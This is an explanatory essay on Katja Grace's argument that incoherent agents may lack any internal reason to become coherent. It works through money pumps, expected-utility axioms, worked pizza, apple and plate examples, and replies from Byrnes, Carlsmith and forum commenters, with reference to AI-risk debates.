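# Katja Grace on Whether Incoherent Agents Are Pushed Toward Coherence

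## Money pumps and the claim that incoherent agents will correct themselves

"Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?" is a short 2021 post by Katja Grace, who researches the future impacts of artificial intelligence and co-founded the AI forecasting project AI Impacts. She asks whether an agent with contradictory preferences has any reason, from its own point of view, to make them consistent.

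The usual view is that incoherent agents are pushed toward coherence, because they will pay money for a series of trades that leads back to where they started. Grace agrees that they will make such trades, but doubts that this gives them a reason to change. Her doubt is hard to follow without a little decision theory.

### Preferences, utility and coherence

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, most often a person. An agent prefers A to B if it finds A more desirable, or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a theory popular among economists says that a preference is a pattern of choice, while most philosophers and decision theorists think it is a judgement that explains the choices. Grace's question makes more sense on the second view, because she supposes that agents have something inside them that could be in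 conflict and that they might revise.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If only the order matters, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent the same preferences as 900, 5, 0. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options, even if it ranks them equally) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C).

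Order stops being enough once the agent has to choose between gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

$$EU = p_1 u(o_1) + p_2 u(o_2) + \dots + p_n u(o_n)$$

The encyclopedia gives the example of a traveller choosing between three holidays, who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. These utilities measure how much better one holiday is than another, as well as ranking them.

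An agent's preferences are coherent if they can be represented as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. The agent does not have to calculate or think in numbers, as long as some assignment of numbers to outcomes fits all its preferences.

### The pizza

Grace takes her example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote for the explanatory website Arbital. A diner prefers onion to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits, because it would need

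$$u(\text{onion}) > u(\text{pineapple}) > u(\text{mushroom}) > u(\text{onion})$$

and no number is greater than itself. Preferences with this shape are cyclic. So far, though, the diner has only failed to fit a piece of mathematics, and Yudkowsky wants to know whether there is anything else wrong with her.

Suppose a customer prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. A waiter is about to bring her a slice of mushroom pizza, and she pays one cent to have pineapple instead. Just before the pineapple arrives, he offers to swap it for onion at no charge, and she accepts. Then he offers to swap the onion for mushroom, and she accepts again. She now has the slice she started with and one cent less. Because her preferences allow him to repeat these trades, philosophers call the arrangement a money pump, meaning a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent,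 that returns it to where it began with less money.

Yudkowsky calls what the diner did a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy does strictly better. She could have kept the mushroom slice and the cent. In another of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have three more apples and the same number of oranges. So as long as she values apples at all, she has done worse than she could have, however she weighs them against oranges.

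The pizza story needs two assumptions, and Yudkowsky states both in his notes. The diner has to prefer pineapple to mushroom by at least a cent, and she has to prefer more money to less. He adds that a reader who dislikes the cent can think of it as the diner's wasted time. The second assumption matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because the diner ends up with the same slice she started with and is worse off only by the cent.

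The argument also doesn't show how she should change, since any of the six strict orderings of the three toppings would protect her.

### Two steps

Grace reads coherence arguments as having two steps. The first is that an agent whose preferences can't be represented by a utility function will do strictly worse, in some way, than it would with some set of preferences that can. For instance, it will lose money for nothing. The second is that the agent therefore has good reason to stop, or that we should expect a reasonable creature to stop once it notices.

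Writers often call the first step a theorem. Yudkowsky refers to a large family of "coherence theorems", though he adds that his own demonstrations are only intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist. The best-known result in the area, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, does not involve losses. They proved that one can represent an agent's preferences over gambles as maximizing expected utility if those preferences satisfy four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, is roughly that mixing the same chance of some third thing into two gambles should not change which one the agent prefers. People break it when they prefer a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. (The second pair is the first pair with a one-third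 chance of nothing mixed into each side.) The fourth, continuity, rules out anyone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second.

That is a theorem about which preferences have a utility function, and it doesn't involve trades or exploiters. It implies that an agent that breaks an axiom lacks a utility function of the right kind, but it doesn't establish whether the agent is worse off as a result.

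Yudkowsky names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument behind his sketches. The theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes an agent that already ranks outcomes completely and transitively, so it doesn't apply to the diner.

Money-pump arguments are separate attempts to show that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms. The most thorough treatment is the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which goes through the axioms one at a time. Gustafsson begins by conceding that the standard pump is not very convincing, because a diner who knows all the offers in advance can reason backwards. She sees that if she accepted onion, she would end up with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she stops at pineapple. She has paid a cent for something she likes better, and nobody has exploited her.

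Gustafsson's repair puts the payment first. In the pizza example, the waiter starts by offering to leave the diner alone with her mushroom slice for one cent. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for onion, and if she refuses that, for pineapple. She would accept the pineapple at the last offer, so the second offer is really a choice between onion and pineapple, and she would take the onion. The first offer is therefore a choice between mushroom less one cent and onion. If she prefers mushroom to onion by more than a cent, she pays to keep the slice she already had, even though she knows what offers would follow and makes no mistake in reasoning.

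Money-pump arguments mainly assume that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Gustafsson adds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, however unlikely. On this basis, he thinks he has compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a nearly compelling one for continuity.

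The money-pump argument for completeness is the weakest of these. An agent can lack a preference between an apple and an orange without being indifferent between them, so it might still not prefer a slightly better apple to the orange. In the simplest pump against such an agent, its preferences allow it to lose but don't force it to. Gustafsson has a stronger version, but he acknowledges that it would fail if rationality required agents to keep to a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it, a requirement he rejects. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness at all. The claim that incoherent agents lose things for nothing is therefore well supported for cyclic preferences, but much weaker as a claim about every departure from expected utility.

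### From losing to reforming

Grant the first step anyway, at least for the diner. Does she have a reason to change her preferences?

She disapproves of the result, since she likes having money, but she also approved of every trade that led to it. Her attitudes conflict, and it is not yet clear why she should resolve the conflict by changing her tastes in pizza rather than by discounting the lost cent. Getting from the first step to the second requires the premise that the loss is a reason, by the agent's own standards, to change its preferences, and that this reason outweighs whatever favoured the trades themselves. An onlooker with coherent preferences assumes this without noticing, because the onlooker sees losing a cent as simply a loss. Grace attacks that premise in her post, mainly through an example with apples and dollars in which an incoherent agent can justify a change in either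 direction.

Like Grace, Joe Carlsmith is dissatisfied with the appeal to money pumps. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023), he considers what people who don't believe in objective moral facts could gain by making their values consistent, and he is equally dissatisfied with the appeal to a brute liking for coherence. He thanks Grace for discussing the subject with him.

Gustafsson's conclusion doesn't show that incoherent agents will correct themselves either. He argues that cyclic preferences are irrational, and says explicitly that he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm. Some critics suggest that an agent could escape the pump by revising its preferences. Gustafsson answers that this concedes the argument, because the agent had to give up its original preferences. He adds that revision is one more option,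 that it can have a cost, and that the agent will decline it if the cost is high enough by the preferences it has before revising. That seems right, and it means that an agent can be irrational by Gustafsson's standard while having, on its present preferences, no sufficient reason to reform. This depends on how much revision costs, so it doesn't show that reform is never worth it.

The second step also runs together a claim about reasons and a prediction. People have excellent reasons to stop smoking and go on smoking. For the prediction, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page of which Grace is the primary author, has a list of what would have to hold before the prospect of loss changed an agent without outside help:

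- The agent can detect the inconsistency. With three toppings this is easy. With thousands of preferences, some of them vague or hard to access, it may not be.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority. Few waiters run money pumps.
- The possibility of loss moves the agent toward coherence. It might instead infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that are each good.
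- The agent is able to alter its own preferences.

The first, second and fourth are practical, and a capable machine could conceivably meet all of them. The third is the missing premise again, and self-knowledge and skill at self-modification would not guarantee it. An agent could understand its cycle perfectly and be fully able to remove it, yet not regard the lost cent as a reason to do so.

### Three routes to coherence

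An agent might become coherent without ever having its own reason to. In her March 2021 essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace remarks that coherence arguments will not "fly in from the platonic realm" and reshape anyone, and she names three ways they could correspond to a real pressure.

An incoherent agent may correct itself. Its designers may also rebuild it so that it stops wasting their money, or a selection process that rewards success may favour versions that waste less. Finally, coherent rivals may outcompete incoherent agents.

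The agent's own view of what counts as a loss matters only when it reforms itself. Designers who intervene go by their own preferences, and they rebuild the machine even if it is content with its cycles. (AI Impacts notes that they may then care less about making the machine coherent than about making it share their preferences.) Nobody's opinion of the loss matters in competition, since a company that keeps paying to reverse its own decisions has less to spend than one that doesn't.

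In the March essay, Grace focuses on self-reform and assumes for the sake of argument that incoherent agents have the incentive people commonly attribute to them. In a footnote, she doubts that a genuinely incoherent creature should necessarily want to reform by its own standards, but leaves that question "for another time". She takes it up in the later post. That post addresses only self-reform, so a reader who accepted all of it could still expect training or competition to produce coherent agents.

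This question came up in debates about AI because some writers argue that advanced systems will become coherent, that coherent systems will competently pursue goals, and that such systems will be dangerous if their goals differ from ours. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputes the inference that a coherent system will competently pursue goals.

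## Grace's argument that incoherence gives no direction for reform

In the March essay, Grace reasoned as if an incoherent agent had reason to reform. She imagined Assistant-Bot, a program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership no better than the $5 one. Grace argued that if the program prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change its policy, and the natural way to do that is to make its preferences more coherent. In a reply to Rohin Shah under the essay, she set out an argument in which anything that "weakly has goals" (it has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes) has reason to become an expected utility maximizer. She seemed to accept that step.

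Grace's doubt already appears in the footnote that postponed the question and on the AI Impacts page of 8 April, in the condition about not inferring that losing money is good. She develops it into an argument in the June post, which she published on her personal blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, rather than through AI Impacts. A link to the post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, is dated 30 June 2021.

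### The argument in steps

Grace writes informally, but her reasoning comes apart into four claims:

1. Losing money for nothing is bad by the standard of an agent with coherent preferences.
2. An incoherent agent in a money pump loses the money through trades that it likes, so by its own valuations the loss is equivalent to a series of improvements.
3. It therefore has no ground for reforming because of the loss while ignoring the trades it liked.
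4. It could defend a change toward less coherence just as well as a change toward more.

The pizza example shows what the equivalence amounts to. Let M be the mushroom slice the diner starts with, and M⁻ the same slice with one cent less in her pocket. Let P⁻ and O⁻ be the pineapple and onion slices, also with a cent less. If ≻ means "better, in her view, than", then her preferences are

$$M^- \succ O^- \succ P^- \succ M \qquad \text{and also} \qquad M \succ M^-$$

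If the diner follows her preferences along the chain, she ends up somewhere better than where she started, but if she compares the end with the start directly, she has lost a cent. The two methods always agree when preferences are coherent. The diner has to choose between them, and her preferences don't determine which she should use.

Two participants in the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* had this argument independently of Grace, and what each says is true of the diner. One maintains that anyone in a money pump gets a surplus from each transaction, since that is why they carry it out. The other replies that they trade away everything they get and end up with strictly less than they started with.

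Grace can't dismiss the loss on the grounds that it is only money. Gustafsson agrees in *Money-Pump Arguments* that giving money away isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it, but his argument works with a loss of anything the agent cares about, and the diner by assumption prefers M to M⁻. The AI Impacts page makes a similar point about an agent that has cyclic preferences among apples, pears and quinces but prefers any fruit to nothing. If money buys fruit, this agent loses fruit it wants when it loses money. So the loss is bad by the incoherent agent's own standard as well as by a coherent agent's. Grace more or less grants this in the June post, where she accepts that losing money is equivalent to losing pizza that you like but complains that it is also equivalent to the pizza improvements.

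The diner could also come to approve of the whole circuit, including the cent she pays, but then she might no longer be incoherent. A contributor to *A confusion about preference orderings* observes that an agent content to go round a cycle forever, paying each time, may like that history of the world, and its preferences among histories need not be cyclic. Grace's argument therefore concerns an agent that likes each trade but has no settled view of the trades taken together.

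This argument supports only the claim that neither the loss nor the trades outweighs the other. Grace uses an example about apples to support the much stronger claim that less coherence is as defensible as more.

### Apples, dollars and bread

An indifference curve joins bundles of goods that an agent values equally. If a shopkeeper is always indifferent between an apple and $1, his curves are straight parallel lines on a graph with apples on one axis and dollars on the other. Four apples lie on the same line as three apples and $1, or two apples and $2. He prefers bundles on lines further from the origin. He will accept any trade that keeps him on his line or moves him outward, so no series of such trades can leave him on a worse line.

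Suppose he is also indifferent between an apple and $2. The two valuations contradict each other only if he holds both for the same apple in the same circumstances. If he valued apples at $2 on Tuesdays and $1 on other days, his tastes would be odd but not contradictory. Grace makes this point in March about a creature with similar views on red balls.

The second valuation adds a second set of parallel lines, which cross the first. As changes in (apples, dollars), buying an apple at $1 is (1, −1) and buying one at $2 is (1, −2). These two changes point in different directions, so together they can produce any change (x, y) at all:

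$$a(1,-1) + b(1,-2) = (x,y) \quad \text{when} \quad a = 2x+y, \quad b = -(x+y)$$

Here *a* is the number of apples he buys at $1 and *b* is the number he buys at $2. A negative number means he sells. If x and y are whole numbers, then *a* and *b* are too, so he trades only whole apples.

For the move from four apples to two, the formula gives *a* = −4 and *b* = 2, so he sells four apples at $1 each and spends the $4 on two apples at $2 each. To gain a dollar, he buys one apple at $1 and sells it at $2. Grace notes that four apples are also equivalent to a debt of $1 (he sells nine apples and buys five, partly on credit), which is equivalent to winning the lottery. He is content with every trade, so she concludes that he is now indifferent to the whole region, "at least implicitly".

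The conflict also affects goods that he values sensibly. Suppose he thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2. Two dollars is worth one apple at his higher price and two apples at his lower price, so the loaf is worth both one apple and two. With fixed exchange rates among *n* goods, the changes that leave a coherent agent indifferent span *n* − 1 dimensions, and things get better or worse in the remaining direction. Adding a single conflicting exchange rate makes the agent indifferent in that direction too. Grace says that the indifference hyperplanes (the many-dimensional versions of the lines) intersect, and the agent becomes effectively indifferent between everything.

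She compares this with logic, where everything follows from a contradiction. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it is not can start from "it is raining" and infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese". Since they also believe it is not raining, they can conclude that the moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove anything else. Grace argues that an agent that evaluates incoherently can likewise reach every evaluation.

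An incoherent agent can conclude that it would be better to make its preferences more coherent, or less coherent, perhaps by adopting $3 as a third price for apples. Grace asks, "Does coherence for some reason win out?" The reasons people have for consistent beliefs wouldn't settle this, because philosophers disagree about those too. Daoust (2020) reports that John Broome and many others are convinced that people ought to be consistent but cannot find a satisfactory argument for it, while Niko Kolodny has argued that there is no reason to be consistent.

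### Reaching a bundle and valuing it

The derivation has a gap. The shopkeeper values four apples the same as $4, and $4 the same as two apples, but it follows that he values four apples the same as two only if his indifference is transitive. It is not, since he is indifferent between $1 and an apple, and between an apple and $2, yet presumably prefers $2 to $1.

That last preference is what makes him incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls preferences monotone if the agent always prefers a larger bundle to a smaller bundle of the same goods. If the shopkeeper didn't have monotone preferences and was indifferent between all bundles, one could assign a utility of 5 to every bundle, and he would always be maximizing expected utility. He would then be coherent and have nothing to reform, so universal indifference can't be a correct description of his state of mind.

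Ordinary indifference is often not transitive. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. Grace had suggested in a footnote to the March essay that an incoherent creature might not have preferences so much as "decision criteria", such as one rule for choosing between X and Y and another for choosing between Y and Z. Those rules needn't imply anything about X and Z. If the shopkeeper is like that, his two prices imply nothing about how he ranks four apples against two, and he can compare them directly and pick the four.

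What the algebra does establish is that he can get from any bundle to any other through trades he accepts. That is a fact about sequences of trades, and it leaves him free to value the bundles differently. (Logicians can make a parallel move. In what they call paraconsistent logics, a contradiction doesn't imply everything, because these logics drop one of the steps that led to the moon being made of cheese.)

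This damages Grace's fourth claim more than her third. The case for becoming less coherent relied on the agent being able to value anything at any amount, which he can do only if he treats everything he can reach as equally good. Without the chaining, his conflict is only among the two prices and his liking for more. He could drop either price. Adding a third would give him more conflicts, and nothing he directly values supports it. But he still has no reason to trust his direct comparison of four apples with two over his approval of the trades between them, so the stalemate remains.

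The example also has a more charitable reading, in which "indifferent" just means that the shopkeeper has no preference either way, so his preferences are incomplete and not contradictory. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid dominated strategies. The shopkeeper could adopt a rule never to accept anything worse than what he has already given up. After selling four apples for $4, he would then refuse to spend the $4 on two apples. He would keep both his prices and lose nothing, so on this reading he has little to reform.

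### Whether incoherence can stay in one place

Grace doesn't claim that every incoherent creature values everything equally. She thinks it should maybe be possible to have "a restricted region of incoherence", and says she hasn't thought it through.

Limiting the number of apples affected isn't enough to contain the problem. Suppose the shopkeeper has two prices only for his fourth apple and is consistent about the first three. He can still gain any number of dollars by repeatedly buying the fourth at $1 and selling it at $2, or lose them by doing the reverse. Since dollars buy bread, the problem spreads to bread again. To contain it, his conflicting prices would have to disappear once his wealth reached certain limits, or he would have to stop exchanging the affected goods for anything else.

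A commenter on the post suggested that people already do the latter with sacred and secular values. One set can be coherent and the other incoherent, the commenter argued, if the person refuses to trade between them or trades in only one direction. Sacred values seem suited to this, since their power comes from eliminating the need to make trade-offs, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*. For example, a widow might spend any amount to recover her husband's ring but refuse to sell it at any price. Even if her preferences between apples and dollars are incoherent, no series of trades she would accept leads from the ring to an apple, so that incoherence doesn't threaten her ranking of the ring above apples.

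The protection is only partial if trade goes one way. The widow could lose all her money on apples and then be unable to pay to recover the ring. Barriers like hers are also uncommon, because most things people want require money or time, and anything with a price in dollars is connected to everything else that has one. Still, such barriers are possible, so one inconsistency need not affect all of an agent's values.

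### Who chooses the offers

The shopkeeper could get rich by being content with both prices. A customer who buys from him at $1 and sells back to him at $2 takes a dollar from him each time, but a friend who buys at $2 and sells back at $1 gives him a dollar. If he accepts every offer and the four possible offers (buying or selling at either price) come up equally often, his gains and losses cancel out on average.

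*Agency and Coherence* draws a similar contrast between environments. Inanimate matter presents situations at random, so incoherent agents fall into traps only by chance, whereas coherent agents will set out to exploit them. Customers who prefer more money to less won't offer the shopkeeper trades that favor him, so he should expect to lose in a market. He loses because of what his customers want, and his own valuations are equally compatible with his getting rich.

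The same symmetry appears in arguments about belief. According to the Dutch Book argument, someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005), the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that such a person will also accept as fair a set of bets that guarantees a gain. The opportunities that incoherence brings along with its dangers help Grace's argument only at first sight, because Hájek's remedy also applies to apples. He considers bets that the person finds favourable as well as those they find merely fair. A coherent shopkeeper who values an apple at $1.50 will gladly buy at $1 and sell at $2, but will refuse to sell at $1 or buy at $2. Coherence therefore protects him from the losses while still letting him make all the gains.

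That is a point in favour of coherence by the incoherent shopkeeper's direct comparisons, in which more money is better. He could reply that he has nothing against selling at $1 either, which returns him to the stalemate. But it is hard to find a similar advantage he would gain by becoming *less* coherent, unless he goes back to chaining his indifferences.

### Slightly incoherent people

Grace gives some evidence against her own argument. Slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything, just as slightly inconsistent people don't think they believe everything. She also has the impression that people become more coherent with time, "rather than less, or a mixture at random".

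If people don't chain their indifferences, the absence of universal indifference is unsurprising. Movement toward coherence is harder to explain, because if an incoherent person's values supported reform equally well in either direction, people should wander. Grace offers only an impression that this movement happens, and in March she had mentioned facts that limit it. Humans are "insistently incoherent" on the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between $1 million and $3 million break independence, and hundreds of thousands of years have not made them coherent. She warned against reading too much into this, since hypocrisy can benefit social animals and some forces may have favoured apparent incoherence. People could well be drifting toward coherence slowly and with large exceptions.

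Even a strong drift wouldn't show that incoherent agents as such have a reason to reform. Whatever moves people in one direction might be peculiar to them. It could be embarrassment at contradicting themselves in front of others, for instance, and a machine might have nothing like that.

Grace therefore ends by asking for help. She writes that if people want to apply coherence arguments to "alien AI minds", it would be nice to have a version that works, even if it is just a clear account of the pragmatic considerations that push human behaviour in one direction. She asks whether anyone has such an account and whether she has misunderstood the arguments, which she says would not be shocking because she mostly hasn't read them.

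## Replies: what could make coherence win

Grace asked whether anyone could explain what pushes people toward coherence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tries to explain it in the longest comment under her post. He thinks people stop going in circles because they notice that they are worse off than when they started.

### Lovely plates and ugly plates

Byrnes assumes that people care about future states of the world, but nobody can think about an entire future at once. People attend to some aspects and ignore others, and come to like or dislike each one separately. He says no "iron law" makes these likes and dislikes consistent, so he expects people to have cyclic preferences by default.

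In his example, someone wins a prize and can choose from three sets:

- A: five lovely plates
- B: fifteen plates, of which five are lovely and ten are ugly
- C: five plates that are merely OK

Between A and B, the winner picks B, because the extra plates are free and could serve as spares. She picks C over B, and A over C, because the plates are nicer on average. Byrnes adapted the case loosely from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and says that as far as he knows nobody has run this exact experiment.

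Suppose a lovely plate is worth 10 points, an OK plate 6 and an ugly plate 1.

| Set | Total points | Average per plate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 6 |

Someone who always went by the total would rank the sets B, A, C, and someone who always went by the average would rank them A, C, B. Both rankings are coherent. The winner's preferences form a cycle because she compares A with B by the total and B with C by the average.

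A reader later told Byrnes that the example made no sense, because B plainly beats C. B has five plates that are better than C's five, plus ten more. Byrnes answered that many people wouldn't think of splitting up the set. If all fifteen plates have the same design and two thirds of them have cracks and chips, people might look at the whole pile and decide they can't eat off it. The reader asked whether those people would also prefer A to B. Byrnes thought some wouldn't, because people who see the same five lovely plates in both sets may realize they could use those and put the rest aside.

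Some people may have this cycle. But if the winner prefers C to B only because she hasn't thought of throwing out the ugly plates, she will presumably change her mind when somebody suggests it. The pizza diner hasn't overlooked anything, so her cycle is harder to remove.

Now suppose someone gives the winner A and charges her 25 cents for each swap, from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. Byrnes expects her to catch on quickly, because she will also compare her position with the one three steps earlier and find that she has the same plates and 75 cents less. He adds that people naturally want to reduce the contradictions among their other preferences, since they can better satisfy all their preferences when those preferences don't conflict. Habits of spotting such contradictions are useful, so people keep them. He compares this to traders who look for arbitrage, the profit available when prices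 are inconsistent, and make prices more consistent in the process.

Byrnes's remark that the person is now doing worse "in every respect" suggests a reason for the winner to trust the long comparison over the individual swaps. Nothing she cares about favours having A and 75 cents less over having A. Swapping A for B, however, raises the total and lowers the average, and swapping B for C does the reverse. Because her considerations all agree about the long comparison but conflict about these two swaps out of the three, she has grounds for revising her preference about one of those two swaps. That both the long comparison and the swaps concern future states doesn't help, since the diner's preferences among toppings concern future states too.

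That answers Grace, but only for an agent whose preferences rest on several considerations. If the diner prefers onion to pineapple for no further reason, nothing she cares about opposes that swap either. Human preferences are probably more like the winner's, which would help explain Grace's impression that people become more coherent with time.

The wish to reduce contradictions is less help with an arbitrary agent, which might not have it. Even in people, Carlsmith doubts that a bare liking for consistency could matter much. He quotes Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, who says he cares about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself. Carlsmith replies that this is one care among many, and he sees no reason to expect it to outweigh concerns about suffering or death. He makes an exception for outright contradictions, since nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, however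 little they care about consistency. But a person can have cyclic preferences and act on them. Byrnes's version of the wish is somewhat more persuasive, because Byrnes values consistency for what it does for his other preferences.

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a LessWrong page of brief notes, the alignment researcher Gillen describes someone who doesn't pick up free money on Tuesdays because she doesn't care about money then. On Wednesday she is annoyed and tries to correct this. Reform has a clear direction here only because she is indifferent on Tuesdays and has no wish to make her Wednesday self poorer. If she instead wanted to give money away on Tuesdays, she would be equally annoyed that day about the money she had kept on Monday, and each self would want to reform the other.

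For AI, Byrnes's short answer is that the designers will have preferences about the future and won't want a machine that values all futures equally, so they will presumably build it accordingly. He has since written that he expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences, but fewer of them as they learn and think more, though the remaining ones might just be harder to notice.

### Creatures that go in circles

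Another commenter under Grace's post doubted that systems in general have any reason to become coherent. A rock, for instance, doesn't spontaneously give itself a goal. The commenter thought creatures were different because evolution produced them. Creatures that go back and forth endlessly tend to die out, either because another species evolves to exploit them or because they waste energy and their competitors don't.

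If selection produces coherence, a creature doesn't need a reason to become coherent. A bird that flew in circles between three nests until it starved might have approved of every flight. Relatives that behaved differently would have had more chicks, and perhaps they felt uneasy when they passed the same tree for the third time. Selection could therefore explain how people got the habits Byrnes describes. But it acts only on cycles that in practice reduce a creature's survival or reproduction. Few of our ancestors chose between gambles worth millions of dollars, so it is unsurprising that people still violate the independence axiom when psychologists offer them such gambles.

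A third commenter reported being happiest when not feeling like an agent, and argued that efficient agency is needed only in adverse situations and has many drawbacks. If so, evolution would favour coherence only until the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. A fourth suggested that choosing at random between options of nearly equal value protects people from exploitation, as it does in rock paper scissors. This wouldn't protect the shopkeeper with two prices for apples, because if he accepted each offer only half the time, a customer could keep repeating the offers he had refused.

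### Keeping the cycle and dropping the money

In a similar discussion under Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, the forum user keith_wynroe pointed out that being money-pumped is bad only for an agent that also prefers not to pay to end up where it started (see LessWrong's *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*). The pump shows that "something has to go", but not that it must be the cyclic preferences. An agent that is free to modify itself could decide that it cares more about those and drop its dislike of paying.

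The diner could protect herself from waiters who charge money by ceasing to care about money. She would still have cyclic preferences among toppings, and so no utility function. A waiter who asked for her time or her coats could still exploit her until she stopped caring about those too. If she instead changed one of her topping preferences to break the cycle, she would protect everything she cares about. An agent that cares about many things therefore has a reason to give up part of its cycle, but the reason is weak if few people try to exploit the agent.

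Alternatively, she could stop minding what she pays to go round the cycle, but still care about money the rest of the time. Byrnes describes a similar customer in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). The customer has no preferences about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, so the cents buy cheap entertainment. Byrnes argues that money-pump stories assume an agent that cares about what it ends up with. Like a diner who approves of the whole cycle, this customer may have nothing to reform.

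Another user, eapi, replied to keith_wynroe by giving up the claim that money pumps show which preferences are allowed, and instead treated them as "engineering/security/survival arguments" about what preferences must be like to remain stable in a hostile environment. keith_wynroe agreed that a hostile environment had probably selected for partial coherence in humans, but didn't see the same pressures acting on advanced AI systems. Supposing that these systems would modify themselves in anticipation of such an environment assumes the self-reform in question.

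An agent can also waste resources without an enemy. In eapi's example, an agent has cyclic preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots, finds all three in one room, and walks between them forever. But eapi conceded that the agent could come to enjoy the walking, which would turn a leak into an expenditure. (Such an agent might also worry us less, eapi added, because while it was walking in circles it wouldn't be competing very hard for resources.)

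The reply about selection is partly right. According to *Agency and Coherence*, machine learning models mostly train alone, so they face less pressure to be coherent than they would among agents trying to exploit them. But they still face some, and with enough training it could add up. A robot that circled the fruit would fail at its task, and training would tend to change it even if it liked circling.

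### What it costs to break a cycle

Carlsmith is less convinced than he used to be that the diner can easily break a cycle by just stopping. His doubts began with a series of conversations and his own reflection.

His main example comes from population ethics. Take a world A, in which 100 people have extremely good lives, at a welfare level of 99. In A+, the same people are at level 100, and a million lizards live somewhere else at level 1, with lives just barely worth living. In Z, every person and every lizard is at level 2. (The figures adapt Carlsmith's.)

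A+ seems better than A, because all the people are better off and the lizards' lives are worth living. Z seems better than A+, because total welfare rises from 1,010,000 to 2,000,200, average welfare rises from about 1 to 2, and everyone is equal. Yet A seems better than Z, because Z replaces a utopia with a gigantic lizard farm. Someone who finds all three judgements compelling has cyclic preferences, and may well be willing to pay some money to keep them.

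Carlsmith imagines arguing with such a person and gives her decent replies. If she can see a money pump coming, she can decide which of the three worlds she would pick if offered them all, make a plan to get it and stick to the plan. This doesn't always work if the options arrive unexpectedly. She might choose chocolate over vanilla and then, on learning that strawberry is also available, pay to switch to vanilla. But she estimates that her lifetime losses from such switches would be small compared with what is at stake with the lizards.

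She also denies that paying to go in a circle is always irrational, and borrows a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A woman would rather have a moderately happy child than none, but would rather have none than pay for an expensive operation that would make the child very happy. If she had a moderately happy child and the operation were available, though, she would be obliged to pay for it. Believing that no such operation exists, she pays to become pregnant. She then learns that it does exist, and pays for it. When she finds out that she isn't pregnant, she pays to avoid becoming so. She has paid three times to return to where she started, and it isn't obvious that she made a mistake. A defender of transitivity can reply that the outcomes differ, because some of them involve violating an obligation. Carlsmith's imagined opponent worries that if defenders may redescribe outcomes whenever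 they like, transitivity will no longer rule anything out.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and ends up paying a dollar to go from A through C and B back to A. Staying at A would have gone against its preference for C over A, stopping at C against its preference for B over C, and stopping at B against its preference for A over B. So the agent can save the dollar only by overriding one of its preferences, which may matter more to it than a dollar. Carlsmith concludes that becoming coherent means giving something up, even apart from the time it takes to work out one's inconsistencies. Someone who wants more money or power might gain more by practising public speaking than by becoming more coherent.

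This also limits what Byrnes can claim. When he says that becoming consistent lets a person satisfy all their preferences better, he assumes that each preference is for more of something, as the plate winner wants more plates and nicer ones. Economists can prove results of this kind if each part of a person has its own utility function. Carlsmith objects that a preference for A over B may concern only that one choice. In that case, an agent that breaks its cycle there leaves the preference unsatisfied, with no gain elsewhere to make up for it.

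He thinks money-pump arguments have a more basic problem than cost. An incoherent agent has no utility function, so defenders of these arguments can't say that it would get more utility by becoming coherent. It could become any of several coherent agents, each of which would be glad of the extra dollar, but it isn't any of them yet, and the dollar gives it no basis for choosing among them.

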